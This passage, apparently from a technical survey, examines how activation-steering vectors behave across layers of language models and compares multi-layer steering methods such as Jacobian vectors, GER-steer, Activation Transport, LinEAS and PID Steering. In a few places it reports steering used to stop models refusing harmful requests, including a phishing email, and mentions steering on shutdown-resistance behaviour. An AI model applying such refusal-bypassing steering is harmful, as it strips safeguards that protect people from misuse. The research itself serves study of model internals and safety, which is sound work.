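In Qwen, consistency was at least 0.8 one layer after injection, fell with distance but never below about 0.3, and rose again near the output. Llama showed a similar pattern with somewhat lower values, about 0.74 one layer after injection and 0.24 at the lowest. Native alignment fell much faster. The table follows Qwen's layer 4 vector.

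| Measured at layer | Consistency | Native alignment | Native alignment ÷ consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 13 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 27 (last) | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The last column is a calculation from their figures. Native alignment is low partly because individual shifts vary from token to token, which lowers their cosine with any fixed vector. If the variation averages out, dividing native alignment by consistency gives the cosine between the average shift and the native vector. The average shift keeps a modest part of the native direction for at least a dozen layers, so Sinii and colleagues' description of the shifts as nearly orthogonal to the later vectors fits individual tokens better than the average.

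The shifts from vectors added at different layers converge by the end of the network. In Qwen, for any two injection layers before the last, the average output shifts have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. These shifts form two clusters, one for layers 0 to 17 and one for layers 18 to 26. The shift from the last layer's vector has a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. A few high-variance dimensions could account for some of the similarity, so it would help to know how similar the output shifts from random vectors are.

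Low native alignment doesn't prove that two layers work differently, since perpendicular vectors can have the same effect. Sinii and colleagues therefore trained perpendicular vectors at layers 14 and 15, and these did worse than the originals. They conclude that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms, but the control supports the weaker claim that directions are not interchangeable at those two layers. A shift from layer 4 could still act through some of the same late components as the layer 14 vector, and the similar output shifts suggest that it does.

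### What the last two vectors do

The last layer's vector can only act directly on the token scores, and in Qwen it mostly favours "To" as the opening word. Among all tokens, "To" has the output direction most similar to the vector, with a cosine of 0.37, and the vector raises its probability most at the first position of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues appended "To" to each prompt and ran the model without steering, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

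In Llama, the favoured word is "Step". When the model always picked its most likely next token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than adding the vector, plausibly because the vector also disturbs every later token.

The second-to-last vector passes through one more block than the last one and has a larger effect. In Qwen, it also favours words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may stop the model from finishing too early. Most of the extra effect comes from the block's MLP, not its attention. Sinii and colleagues got over half of the vector's gain by adding it after attention, and recovered the rest by adding it to the value input of a single attention head. That head passes on the same contribution wherever it attends, because the vector is present at every position and attention weights add up to 1. The vector therefore doesn't need to change which tokens the model attends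 to.

### Trained vectors and differences of means

Several of these results may not apply to difference-of-means vectors. Reinforcement learning looks for any direction that raises the score, so training at different layers can produce different solutions. Two training runs at the *same* layer might also produce different vectors, so low native alignment could reflect variation between runs more than semantic drift. Repeating the training with other random seeds would show how much of it comes from that variation.

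Difference-of-means vectors from different layers are more closely related, because they come from the same examples at successive points in one computation. A propagated difference of means might therefore match the later native vectors better. It might also have less effect, since it isn't optimized to change the output. The opening-word result is also specific to the task, since there is no reason to expect a last-layer vector for flattery to favour "To".

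A researcher can apply the same method by adding a difference-of-means vector at one layer, recording how it shifts the activations at every later layer, and comparing those shifts with vectors computed directly at those layers from different questions.

### Normalisation

Each block normalises its input, and this step alone can weaken a vector. Leaving out the learned weights, the usual version in these models divides the activation by its length and multiplies it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. For a small added vector, the normalised input changes by about

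$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|h\|}\Big(v - (\hat{h}\cdot v)\,\hat{h}\Big)$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the activation scaled to length 1. The fraction is the reason that dose matters more than raw length. The bracket removes the part of the vector that lies along the activation, because lengthening an activation without turning it makes no difference after normalisation.

A large added vector also shrinks the original content of the stream when the next layer normalises its input. A vector perpendicular to the activation and equally long reduces that content to 71 per cent of its former size, and one twice as long reduces it to 45 per cent. Some of the damage from heavy steering may come from this loss rather than from the added concept.

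The learned normalisation weights multiply each entry separately, so they can suppress some directions and amplify others. This kind of rescaling may explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B responds poorly to vectors at layers 23 and 24. When Sinii and colleagues trained the layer 24 vector to act just after layer 25's first normalisation instead of before it, the vector did about as well as the layer 25 vector.

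### Later components that push back

Later components can also act against a change. Researchers first noticed this when they deleted part of a model and other parts compensated, partly preserving the behaviour. This effect is called "self-repair". Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components oppose the signal all the time, rather than switching on after damage as the name suggests, and that deleting the signal merely ends their opposition.

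They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved the activations of these neurons step by step from their normal value to their value on the opposite statement. At each step they measured how much each later direction supported the correct verdict. The contribution $E$ of most directions followed a straight line:

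$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value, and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the altered neurons. Ahmad and colleagues call $\lambda$ a dose, but it doesn't measure relative length. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, so they counteracted the signal, and 16 had a positive slope, so they passed it on. This ratio does not describe models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues picked directions linked to words for truth and falsehood.

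Changing a neuron's activation is a narrow kind of steering, because it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. If later components oppose an added vector in proportion to its size, they cancel a fixed share of its effect, and doubling the multiplier doubles what remains. This compensation has the same effect as using too small a multiplier, so a larger one fixes it. Their opposition levels off once the signal is pushed past its opposite value, so a larger share of a very strong vector might get through.

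The very next layer can oppose what a layer adds to the residual stream. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the additions of successive layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers' additions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, mainly in the first two thirds of the network. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern. Scaling up one layer's addition made the next layer oppose it more strongly, roughly in proportion.

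Patrawala and colleagues used the Jacobian of a single layer, the matrix $B$ from earlier, to see which directions the layer opposes. They averaged the matrix with its transpose and computed the eigenvectors of the result, which are directions that the averaged matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer cancels the direction, 0 means that it leaves the direction unchanged, and 0.5 means that it enlarges it by half. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues for the main components of the previous layer's addition clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the layer removed some parts of the addition and strengthened others.

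A layer may preserve the information in a direction even when the eigenvalue is −1. It could cancel that direction and write the same content along a new one. The eigenvalue would look the same, because averaging with the transpose keeps only the part of the layer's response along the original direction. Determining whether the layer erased the content or moved it requires the full response $Bv$, including the part perpendicular to $v$.

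Patrawala and colleagues suggest that correction explains why steering often needs very large multipliers, and that vectors along uncorrected directions might work better. They didn't test either idea on steering vectors.

Models can also resist steering over the course of an answer. In experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, a steered model sometimes went off topic and then corrected itself. Features linked to self-correction were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in ordinary correct answers, and still 2.1 times as active afterwards. The vector probably still had some influence after the answer returned to the topic, so a score based only on the final text would understate the vector's effect.

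### Plateaus and thresholds

If later layers oppose an added vector in proportion to its strength, they weaken it by the same share at every strength. But some small changes appear to have almost no effect until they cross a threshold. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) rotated activations without changing their length and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed, in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. The output changed slowly around natural activations, so nearby activations became more alike. Between two natural activations there was usually a barrier where the output changed quickly. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance mostly lacked such barriers.

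Finlayson and colleagues argue that steering works by carrying an activation across a barrier into another basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they moved the first token of an answer into the refusal basin, and the model refused to explain why the sky is blue. They steered at only one position, but more strongly than usual.

If this account is right, the best steering strength varies from one activation to the next. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese at layer 16, choosing each strength so that the activation landed at the bottom of the next basin. On 10,000 held-out Wikipedia tokens, the model's top prediction was a Chinese token 69.1 per cent of the time, compared with 68.1 per cent for the best fixed strength and 59.2 per cent for the unadjusted vector. On other web text, the figures were 77.9 per cent with strengths chosen for each activation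 and 74.8 per cent with a fixed strength. Using the basins to choose the strength helps, but a single well-tuned strength gives most of the benefit.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether plateaus treat concept directions differently from others. They rotated activations at an early layer, usually layer 2, and recorded the angle at which the change near the output passed a threshold. They then did the same for mixtures of two directions. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts of each direction, measured relative to the amount that reaches the threshold alone, the boundary fits

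$$x_1^{\,p} + x_2^{\,p} = 1$$

With $p = 2$, a mixture of two directions breaks through as easily as either direction alone, but with a larger $p$ it has to be longer. The average $p$ was 2.42 for pairs of difference-of-means directions in Gemma-2-9B, and values were also above 2 in five other models. Random directions gave 2.03, and differences between randomly paired activations, which resemble a steering vector made only of noise, gave 2.05.

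The preference for concept directions is small. At $p = 2.42$, an even mixture has to be only about 6 per cent longer than at $p = 2$. When noise or a confound dilutes a steering vector, most of the lost effect therefore comes from the vector containing less of the concept, and only a little comes from this preference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also note that plateaus could reflect general robustness rather than a mechanism that corrects errors in particular features.

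Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions where small changes to an activation hardly affect the output. These regions have sharp boundaries, which become clearer as training progresses or models get larger. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, describe the same effect when they move gradually from one input's activation to another's. The later activations change little for most of the way, then jump.

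These thresholds seem to conflict with the straight lines that Xu and colleagues found for small multipliers. Averaging over prompts may reconcile the two results, because sharp thresholds at different multipliers can average to a gradual curve. Steering vectors also point in directions to which the output is unusually sensitive, so they may leave a plateau sooner than random vectors. Plotting the effect for individual prompts at finely spaced multipliers would test both explanations.

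Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement. A vector added at an early layer therefore passes through more layers that can use it, but also more that can damp it.

### Vectors from the Jacobian

A researcher can also look for the directions at a layer that have the largest effect on later layers, rather than the directions in which examples differ. For small changes, the direction with the largest effect is the top right singular vector of $J$, the unit vector $v$ that maximizes $\|Jv\|$. In the two-dimensional example, this vector is about (0.79, 0.62), and the block stretches it by a factor of 1.28. It differs from the concept's direction, the native vector (1, 0), which the block stretches by a factor of only 1.12.

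In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, a 2026 workshop paper, Ayyub and Strand use these vectors for steering. Computing a full Jacobian for a large model takes a lot of compute, so they start with random vectors, apply $J$ and then its transpose, rescale, and repeat. The components with the largest effect grow fastest and soon dominate. About 15 forward passes give several vectors for one pair of layers, which makes it practical to cover every pair in a model. *An exploration of the J lens* applies the same decomposition to the Jacobian from a layer to the model's output, to describe the directions through which that layer can influence the output.

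The method finds vectors that the model is sensitive to on the chosen prompt, without being given a concept to look for, so the researcher then has to work out what each vector does. *Power Steering*, a forum post with a fuller account of the method, reports that it works best on prompts where the model is balanced between two behaviours, such as refusing and complying. On a request for a phishing email, the top vector from each of six layers between 5 and 16 of Qwen3-8B stopped the model from refusing.

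For a fixed source layer, the top vector hardly depended on the target layer where the effect was measured. The layer 14 vectors trained to affect layers 19 and 27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Vectors from different source layers pointed in different directions but had the same effect on refusal. The post interprets this as the model representing refusal differently at each layer. The vectors could also be separate ways to influence the same later decision, since several perpendicular vectors with the same source and target layers also stopped the refusals. Propagating the layer 7 vector to layer 14 and comparing the result with the layer 14 vector would help distinguish between these explanations.

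Ayyub and Strand compared Jacobian vectors with CAA on seven tests of risky behaviour in Qwen3-14B. They also tested MELBO, an older method that trains a vector of fixed length to cause the largest possible change at a later layer. Both Jacobian vectors and MELBO steered more strongly than CAA and transferred better from one test to another. The Jacobian vectors closely matched MELBO on answer scores and did slightly worse on generated text, but needed only a fraction of the compute.

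*Power Steering* describes an earlier comparison on two of these behaviours, accepting correction and resisting shutdown, but the way it was run makes the advantage over CAA harder to interpret. The CAA vector came from 150 prompts and acted at layer 22, while the Jacobian and MELBO vectors came from one prompt and acted at layer 7. The author also picked the best of 12 candidates for each of the newer methods using results on the evaluation prompts, which favours them over a single CAA vector. CAA had a clear advantage in that the model always chose an answer, whereas large multiples of the other vectors often left it without a clear choice.

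The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the vector's direction from the effects of the layer, the dose and the selection of candidates. Running CAA at layer 7 as well, with matched doses and separate prompts for choosing the candidates, would show whether the Jacobian gives better directions or layer 7 is a better place to steer.

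## Methods that combine information across layers

A steering vector computed at layer 13 uses only that layer's activations. Some methods combine information from several layers, either to make a better vector or to steer at many layers without one addition interfering with the next. These methods make different assumptions about what stays constant with depth. GER-steer assumes that a concept keeps one direction through the whole network, while feature matching assumes only that it changes slowly between neighbouring layers. Activation Transport assumes nothing about directions, because it measures the activations again after each intervention.

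### One direction for every layer

Jiang and colleagues proposed GER-steer in March 2026. According to a secondary summary, the method starts from how each layer updates the residual stream. For each question $i$, it takes what layer $\ell$ adds on the example that shows the concept and subtracts what the layer adds on the other example:

$$u_{\ell,i} = \left(a_{\ell,i}^{+} - a_{\ell-1,i}^{+}\right) - \left(a_{\ell,i}^{-} - a_{\ell-1,i}^{-}\right)$$

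The method stacks these differences, from all layers and questions, as the rows of one matrix. It then finds the leading singular vector $\hat{g}$, the unit direction along which the rows have the largest total squared length. Finally, it strengthens the part of each layer's raw vector that lies along $\hat{g}$. In its simplest form this would be

$$v'_\ell = v_\ell + \beta\,(\hat{g}\cdot v_\ell)\,\hat{g}$$

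where $\beta$ sets the amount.

Combining information across layers could reduce estimation noise. A direction that recurs in the updates of many layers is less likely to be due to chance in the sample, and subtracting one layer's activations from the next layer's removes noise that the residual stream carries forward unchanged. But combining layers would also strengthen a confound that many of them write to the stream.

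The method depends on one direction being a fair description of the concept at every layer. A few calculations show where that could go wrong (they are analysis, not published tests). If the method divides every update by the same number, then apart from that factor a question's updates add up to

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} u_{\ell,i} = d_{L,i} - d_{0,i}$$

which is the difference between the two examples at the last layer minus their difference at the embedding. Layers that make large updates supply most of this total. They influence $\hat{g}$ even more, because a singular vector depends on squared lengths. Suppose updates grow as fast as activations do. At the 33 per cent per layer that *Intrinsic Structure* measured in Qwen3-8B-Base, an update ten layers later is 17 times as long and counts about 300 times as much. At Gemma-2-2B's 8 per cent, it counts only about five times as much. In a model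 like Qwen, the "global" direction could mostly describe the last layers, where the model is choosing words. Scaling each layer's updates to the same typical length would fix this, but it would also give more weight to early layers where the concept hasn't appeared yet.

Directions that turn between layers cause a different problem. In the toy model, the native vector changes from (2, −1, 0) to (1, 2, 0), so the two updates are (2, −1, 0) and (−1, 3, 0). Their leading singular vector is about (0.53, −0.85, 0). With $\beta = 1$, the method changes the two native vectors to about (3.0, −2.6, 0) and (0.4, 3.0, 0). The original vectors were perpendicular, but the new ones have a cosine of −0.56, so a step meant to make them more consistent has made them less so. This happens because a block that replaces a direction has to subtract the old one, so $\hat{g}$ mixes the new direction with the negative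 of the old. If the block instead keeps the old direction and adds (2, 4, 0), $\hat{g}$ points along the addition alone, and the method leaves the earlier vector unchanged.

GER-steer therefore looks better suited to vectors like the hint vectors in Gemma-3 12B, which stayed similar across 26 layers, than to the risk-taking vectors, which were almost unrelated after eight layers. A researcher could check whether it suits a particular concept by computing $\hat{g}$ separately from the lower and upper halves of the network, using different questions for each half. If the two results don't match, no single direction describes both halves.

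### How additions build up

The obvious alternative is to let every layer have its own direction and add each native vector at its own layer. The trouble is that the residual stream keeps what a researcher puts into it. Suppose a researcher adds vectors of equal length at 12 successive layers, and the blocks in between ignore them. The total length depends on how similar the vectors are:

| How the 12 vectors relate | Total length, relative to one vector |
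|---|---|
| All identical | 12 |
| Cosine halves every two layers | 7.3 |
| All perpendicular | 3.5 |

The middle row uses roughly the rate at which the risk-taking vectors turned. Turning limits the build-up, but even 12 perpendicular vectors at a dose of 25 per cent each would add up to 87 per cent of the activation's length, if activations did not grow. Reducing the dose with depth helps only somewhat. The rule in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, which starts at 30 per cent and falls to zero at layer 31, would add up to 480 per cent if applied to one constant direction at all 32 layers. Keeping the dose at 30 per cent throughout would add up to 960 per cent.

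Deng (2026), in *GEMS*, measured this build-up in Qwen3.5-4B-Base by adding three vectors, for empathy, accountability and minimalism, to the attention output of layers 9 to 20. By layer 20, activations were 3.4 times their normal length. The probability of the model's top next token fell from 43 to 11 per cent. Even at a lower strength, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 15 to about 80,000. Because every layer received three vectors, the experiment does not separate the effect of steering many layers from that of steering towards several concepts.

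A comparison in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) better isolates the effect of the number of layers. They used CAA to reduce toxic language in four models, first at the middle layer and then at all layers, with a multiplier of 1 in both cases. CAA hardly changed toxicity at the middle layer. At all layers, it cut the share of toxic continuations in Gemma-2-2B from 4.0 to 0.8 per cent, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 53 to 27 per cent, which is about what guessing would give. DeepSeek-7B became almost completely non-toxic, but its perplexity was above 1,000. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues discount these toxicity scores because random text isn't toxic either.

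A smaller multiplier at all layers might have done better, but the paper reports no results for one. Each vector also came from only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. Because every layer's vector used the same sentences, the estimation noise probably pointed in similar directions at neighbouring layers and built up along with the signal.

### Keeping the length fixed

One response is to rescale the activation to its original length after each addition. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares this "renormalized" version of CAA with others. Rescaling keeps the length from growing, but repeated additions can still turn the activation further toward the steering direction. Suppose a researcher makes 12 additions along one direction, each 25 per cent as long as the original activation, to an activation that starts out perpendicular to that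 direction. The original content ends up as 32 per cent of the activation's length with plain addition but only 13 per cent with rescaling, because each rescaling shrinks the original content and the next addition is again a full 25 per cent. At many layers, rescaling can therefore preserve less of the model's own computation than plain addition does.

Spherical steering, another method in the same paper, instead turns each activation until its cosine with the concept's direction reaches a chosen value, then restores its original length. If an activation already has that cosine when it arrives at the next layer, the method changes nothing, so repeating it does no further harm. This relies on the direction being the same at both layers, because if the native direction has turned, the method will turn the activation again.

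GEMS restricts what a layer can write instead of rescaling the whole stream. It replaces the attention output $\Delta H$ with a mixture of the same length:

$$H_{\text{target}} = \|\Delta H\|\left(w_{\text{base}}\,\hat{u} + \sum_i w_i\,e_i\right), \qquad w_{\text{base}}^2 + \sum_i w_i^2 = 1$$

Here $\hat{u}$ is the original direction of the attention output, and the $e_i$ are the steering directions after the method has made them perpendicular to $\hat{u}$ and to one another. The intervention is strongest at layer 14 and weakens with distance from it in either direction. It does not remove what is already in the residual stream or the MLP's own output.

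With three non-mathematical directions injected this way, the model solved 98 per cent of problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 92 per cent without steering and 4 per cent with unconstrained addition. However, Deng's main weights of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04 make the added vector only about 15 per cent as long as the attention output. GEMS may preserve accuracy partly because its steering is weak. A fair comparison would use unconstrained addition at a strength that changes the text by the same amount.

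Deng also attributes part of the collapse to interference between the three vectors. Each had a cosine of about 0.65 with the final activation when added alone, but only about 0.4 when all three were added together. Simple addition can't explain a fall that large, because the vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.74 to 0.87, and the sum of three vectors that similar has a cosine above 0.9 with each of them. The later blocks' response to such a strong disturbance is a more likely cause.

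### Adding only what is new

Steering with native vectors at several layers also applies the same contrast more than once. The vector at layer 20 already includes whatever the residual stream carried up from layer 19, so adding both vectors adds that part twice.

Researchers can avoid this by adding the full native vector at the first steered layer and, at each later layer, only the change from the layer before, $v_\ell - v_{\ell-1}$. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues on directions for character traits, uses this idea for its multi-layer vectors. These additions sum to the native vector at the last steered layer. If the native vectors are identical at 12 layers, every addition after the first is zero, so the total has the length of one vector instead of 12.

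This sum is right only if the blocks leave the added vector alone. Take the earlier two-dimensional example, where the native vector changes from (1, 0) to (1, 3). On a new prompt, the block in between turns an added (1, 0) into (1, 0.5), so part of the later vector arrives without help. The researcher now has three options at the later layer:

| What the researcher adds | Vector | Total shift at that layer |
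|---|---|---|
| The native vector | (1, 3) | (2, 3.5) |
| The increment | (0, 3) | (1, 3.5) |
| The part still missing | (0, 2.5) | (1, 3) |

The increment fixes the first entry but overshoots on the second, because the block has already supplied 0.5 of that entry. Only the last option matches the native vector. In general, the missing part is the native vector minus the propagated shift. If the blocks respond to the added vector exactly as they respond to the natural contrast, nothing is missing, and every increment shifts the activations further than needed.

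Increments are also noisier relative to their size when the native vector changes slowly, because each increment is the difference between two similar vectors. Estimating both vectors from the same questions helps, because the noise that the residual stream carries from one layer to the next then cancels. To measure drift, the two vectors should instead come from different questions.

### Measuring again after each intervention

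The missing part can be estimated directly by steering one layer and then running the model again. This is what Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, do. Their method, Activation Transport or AcT, works as follows:

1. Run the model on source examples, such as toxic sentences, and target examples, such as non-toxic ones.
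2. At the first chosen layer, fit a map that makes the source activations resemble the target activations.
3. Run the source examples again with that map switched on, and fit the next layer's map to the activations that result.
4. Repeat until every chosen layer has a map.

Linear-AcT maps each entry of the activation separately, using $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$. For each entry, it sorts the source and target values, pairs them by rank, and fits a straight line to the pairs. Fixing $\omega$ at 1 gives Mean-AcT, in which $\beta$ is the difference of means. A strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how far each activation moves toward its mapped value, with 1 moving it all the way. The maps act on attention outputs or on normalisation outputs inside the blocks, not on the residual stream.

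Fitting Mean-AcT one layer at a time, in order, makes each layer's vector the difference that remains after steering at all earlier layers. The method therefore makes no assumption about how directions rotate across layers or how blocks respond to steering.

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues tested whether the order matters by comparing layers fitted in sequence with layers fitted all at once on unsteered activations. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar comparison in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*. Both teams had two models continue 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, first with all layers fitted at once and then in sequence.

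| Team | Model | Method | Toxicity classifier | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Mean-AcT | 0.62 → 0.54 | 4.47 → 4.10 |
| | | Linear-AcT | 0.65 → 0.56 | 4.40 → 4.14 |
| | Llama-3-8B | Mean-AcT | 1.40 → 1.38 | 6.73 → 5.60 |
| | | Linear-AcT | 1.38 → 1.35 | 6.55 → 6.68 |
| Nguyen, Vu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Mean-AcT | 1.12 → 0.68 | 5.20 → 3.23 |
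| | | Linear-AcT | 0.95 → 1.00 | 5.37 → 4.13 |
| | Llama-3-8B | Mean-AcT | 1.78 → 1.21 | 6.56 → 5.09 |
| | | Linear-AcT | 1.87 → 1.68 | 6.55 → 6.47 |

(For Gemma, the first team's figures are for maps at the normalisation outputs, where AcT worked best.)

In the original experiments, most of the gains from sequential fitting are smaller than the variation between runs. The second team found clear gains for Mean-AcT, of about a third on the classifier in both models, and mixed results for Linear-AcT. Sequential fitting probably helps difference-of-means vectors, but by an amount that depends on the set-up. Fitting all layers at once already achieves most of the reduction from the unsteered toxicity of 4 to 6 per cent on the classifier.

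Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose slightly in all eight comparisons, by between 0.1 and 0.5. If the early steering had carried through to later layers, sequential fitting should have added smaller changes there and done less damage. The stronger effect and higher perplexity together suggest instead that later layers had partly undone the earlier changes and the new fit added more to compensate. That would agree with the evidence that later components counteract earlier changes, but neither team reports the lengths of the vectors, which would settle the question.

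Sequential fitting also makes later maps depend on earlier ones, because it fits each map to activations that the earlier maps have changed at full strength. If a user sets $\lambda$ to 0.5 or removes an early map, the later maps receive activations unlike the ones they were fitted to.

### Training all layers together

Sequential fitting looks only backwards, because the first map takes no account of what it will do to later layers. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues train all the maps at once. Their method, LinEAS, uses the same straight-line maps and adjusts them together to minimize

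$$\sum_{\ell} \Delta\!\left(\text{steered source activations at } \ell,\ \text{target activations at } \ell\right)$$

where $\Delta$ sorts the two sets of values for each entry and adds up the squared gaps. Changing an early map affects the loss at every later layer, so training can give up some accuracy early on to avoid a problem later. Training took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT.

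Using 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS reduced toxic continuations in Gemma-2-2B from 4.0 to 0.7 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for Linear-AcT, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point. The advantage was smaller in two Qwen models and absent in DeepSeek-7B. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues applied each method at the site where it worked best, which was the normalisation outputs for LinEAS and the attention output for Linear-AcT. LinEAS also had twice as many parameters in Gemma. In the earlier paper, Linear-AcT did best at Gemma's normalisation outputs, so some of the gap may come from the site rather than from joint training.

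A test with two concepts better supports the idea that joint training disturbs the model less. The researchers trained a separate map for each concept, such as "elephant" or "football", then applied two at once. Linear-AcT was slightly better than LinEAS at producing a single concept, succeeding 82 per cent of the time against 73. But with two maps active, Linear-AcT produced both concepts in the same text only 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for LinEAS. A version of LinEAS that changes fewer entries reached 19 per cent, slightly more than prompting for both concepts.

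LinEAS matches activations at the layers it steers, so any confound in the two sets of sentences also affects the steering. It also moves activations towards the target at every chosen layer, including layers where the difference between the two sets may have no effect on behaviour.

### Feedback from layer to layer

Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller treats depth as if it were time. In engineering, a controller measures the gap between a system's state and its target and applies a correction. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues treat the difference of means at layer $k$ as that gap, $r_k$, and build the steering vector $u_k$ from three terms:

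$$u_k = c_P\, r_k + c_I\,(r_0 + r_1 + \cdots + r_{k-1}) + c_D\,(r_k - r_{k-1})$$

The constants $c_P$, $c_I$ and $c_D$ weight the proportional, integral and derivative terms that give PID Steering its name. The proportional term is ordinary steering. The integral term adds up the gaps from all earlier layers, and the derivative term responds to the latest change in the gap. Researchers can measure the gaps on unsteered activations or in sequence, as AcT does.

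The integral term addresses a weakness of ordinary steering. Suppose each block passes on the gap unchanged and adds one unit to it. If steering removes half of the gap at every layer, the gap settles at 2, where steering removes one unit and the next block adds one. If steering removes the whole gap, the next block still adds a unit. The integral term keeps growing as long as a gap remains, until it cancels in advance what the next block will add. It can overshoot, and the derivative term damps the overshoot.

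This works only if successive blocks keep adding the gap in much the same direction. If the gap turns from (2, −1, 0) to (1, 2, 0), the integral term keeps adding the old direction at layers that may no longer use it. The derivative term resembles an increment and contains the change. But Nguyen, Vu and colleagues found that small values of $c_D$, from 0.01 to 0.05, worked well, so the term contributes little.

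Their demonstration doesn't test this assumption. They plot the dot product between the initial gap and the gap at each later layer, in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and in an untrained model with 150 layers. With the proportional term alone, the dot product settles above zero. Adding the integral term brings it to about zero. But the dot product also goes to zero if the gap becomes perpendicular to its initial direction. Plotting the gap's length would show whether it had shrunk or only turned.

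Their mathematical guarantees are similarly limited. The integral term is guaranteed to remove a lasting gap only if the gains are small enough to keep the system stable, and the guarantee excludes any part of the disturbance that steering at the previous layer cannot affect. It also describes the behavior after arbitrarily many layers, while a real model has perhaps 30.

PID Steering did somewhat better than sequential Mean-AcT, reducing toxic continuations from 0.68 to 0.51 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and from 1.21 to 0.72 per cent in Llama-3-8B. The Gemma result is hardly different from the 0.54 per cent that Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues had reported for Mean-AcT. A second test steered models to answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. PID Steering succeeded more often than a plain difference of means in all five models in the main results, by 1.6 to 5.8 percentage points. The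 integral term also makes the vectors longer wherever the gaps point the same way, so some of this improvement could come from stronger steering. Plain vectors with a larger multiplier would be the right control.

PID Steering computes its vectors from measurements on the training examples and then keeps them fixed. Despite its name, it uses no feedback while the model is answering a user, so it steers a prompt that already has the desired property as strongly as one that lacks it.

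Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, do adjust the strength during the answer. Their method, DSAS, trains a classifier at each layer to recognise activations from the unwanted kind of text. The classifier's output, a number $g$ between 0 and 1, then sets how much of the intervention to apply to each token:

$$h' = (1 - g)\,h + g\,T(h)$$

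where $T$ is any existing steering method. If an early layer has already moved the activation away from the unwanted kind of text, later classifiers should give lower values and the later layers should steer less. This would limit the build-up at exactly the tokens where it would otherwise occur.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that adding DSAS to CAA, LinEAS and a method based on classifier directions improved the balance between reducing toxicity and preserving ability. They discuss a weakness in the method: its classifiers are trained on unsteered activations but receive steered ones in use. They argue that this is harmless because their results already include the mismatch. Their argument holds for the steering strengths they tested, but a classifier's output can be arbitrary far from its training data, so the gates may fail under heavy steering, where they matter most.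 A second version of DSAS trains the gates jointly with LinEAS maps, which should reduce the problem.

### Matching features between layers

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) matches sparse autoencoder features across layers by comparing their directions. For each feature, the method finds the features with the highest cosine similarity in the neighbouring layer's residual stream and in the attention and MLP outputs between the two layers. It uses only the autoencoders' dictionaries and needs no text. The matches form a graph that shows where a feature first appears, what changes it and where it ends. The paper reports that steering with several features along one path at once can work better than steering with a single feature.

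Matching features in small steps allows the direction to turn. If neighbouring features have a cosine of 0.9, each step can turn the direction by 26 degrees, and four steps can take it past a right angle even though every match has a high cosine. No single direction could follow such a path. However, mistakes accumulate with each step. If each match is correct nine times out of ten, only about 35 per cent of ten-step paths are correct throughout.

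The method also fails to track a concept when a single block moves it to a new direction, because the cosines don't link the old feature to the new one. Comparing when the two features are active on the same text could reveal the link, but the method was designed to work without data.

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) also steers every layer at once with one feature per layer, but it selects the features through correlations measured while the model generates text, without matching them across layers. The features at two layers therefore need not represent the same thing. This removes the assumption about directions, but selecting by correlation can pick up a confound as easily as the intended concept.

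### Steering every layer with first-order vectors

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent results on steering all layers. They derive steering vectors from fine-tuning instead of activation differences. For each behaviour, they train an adapter, a small set of changes to the model's weights, and scale it by a strength $s$. The steering vector at a layer is the rate at which the layer's output changes as $s$ increases from zero, averaged over prompts.

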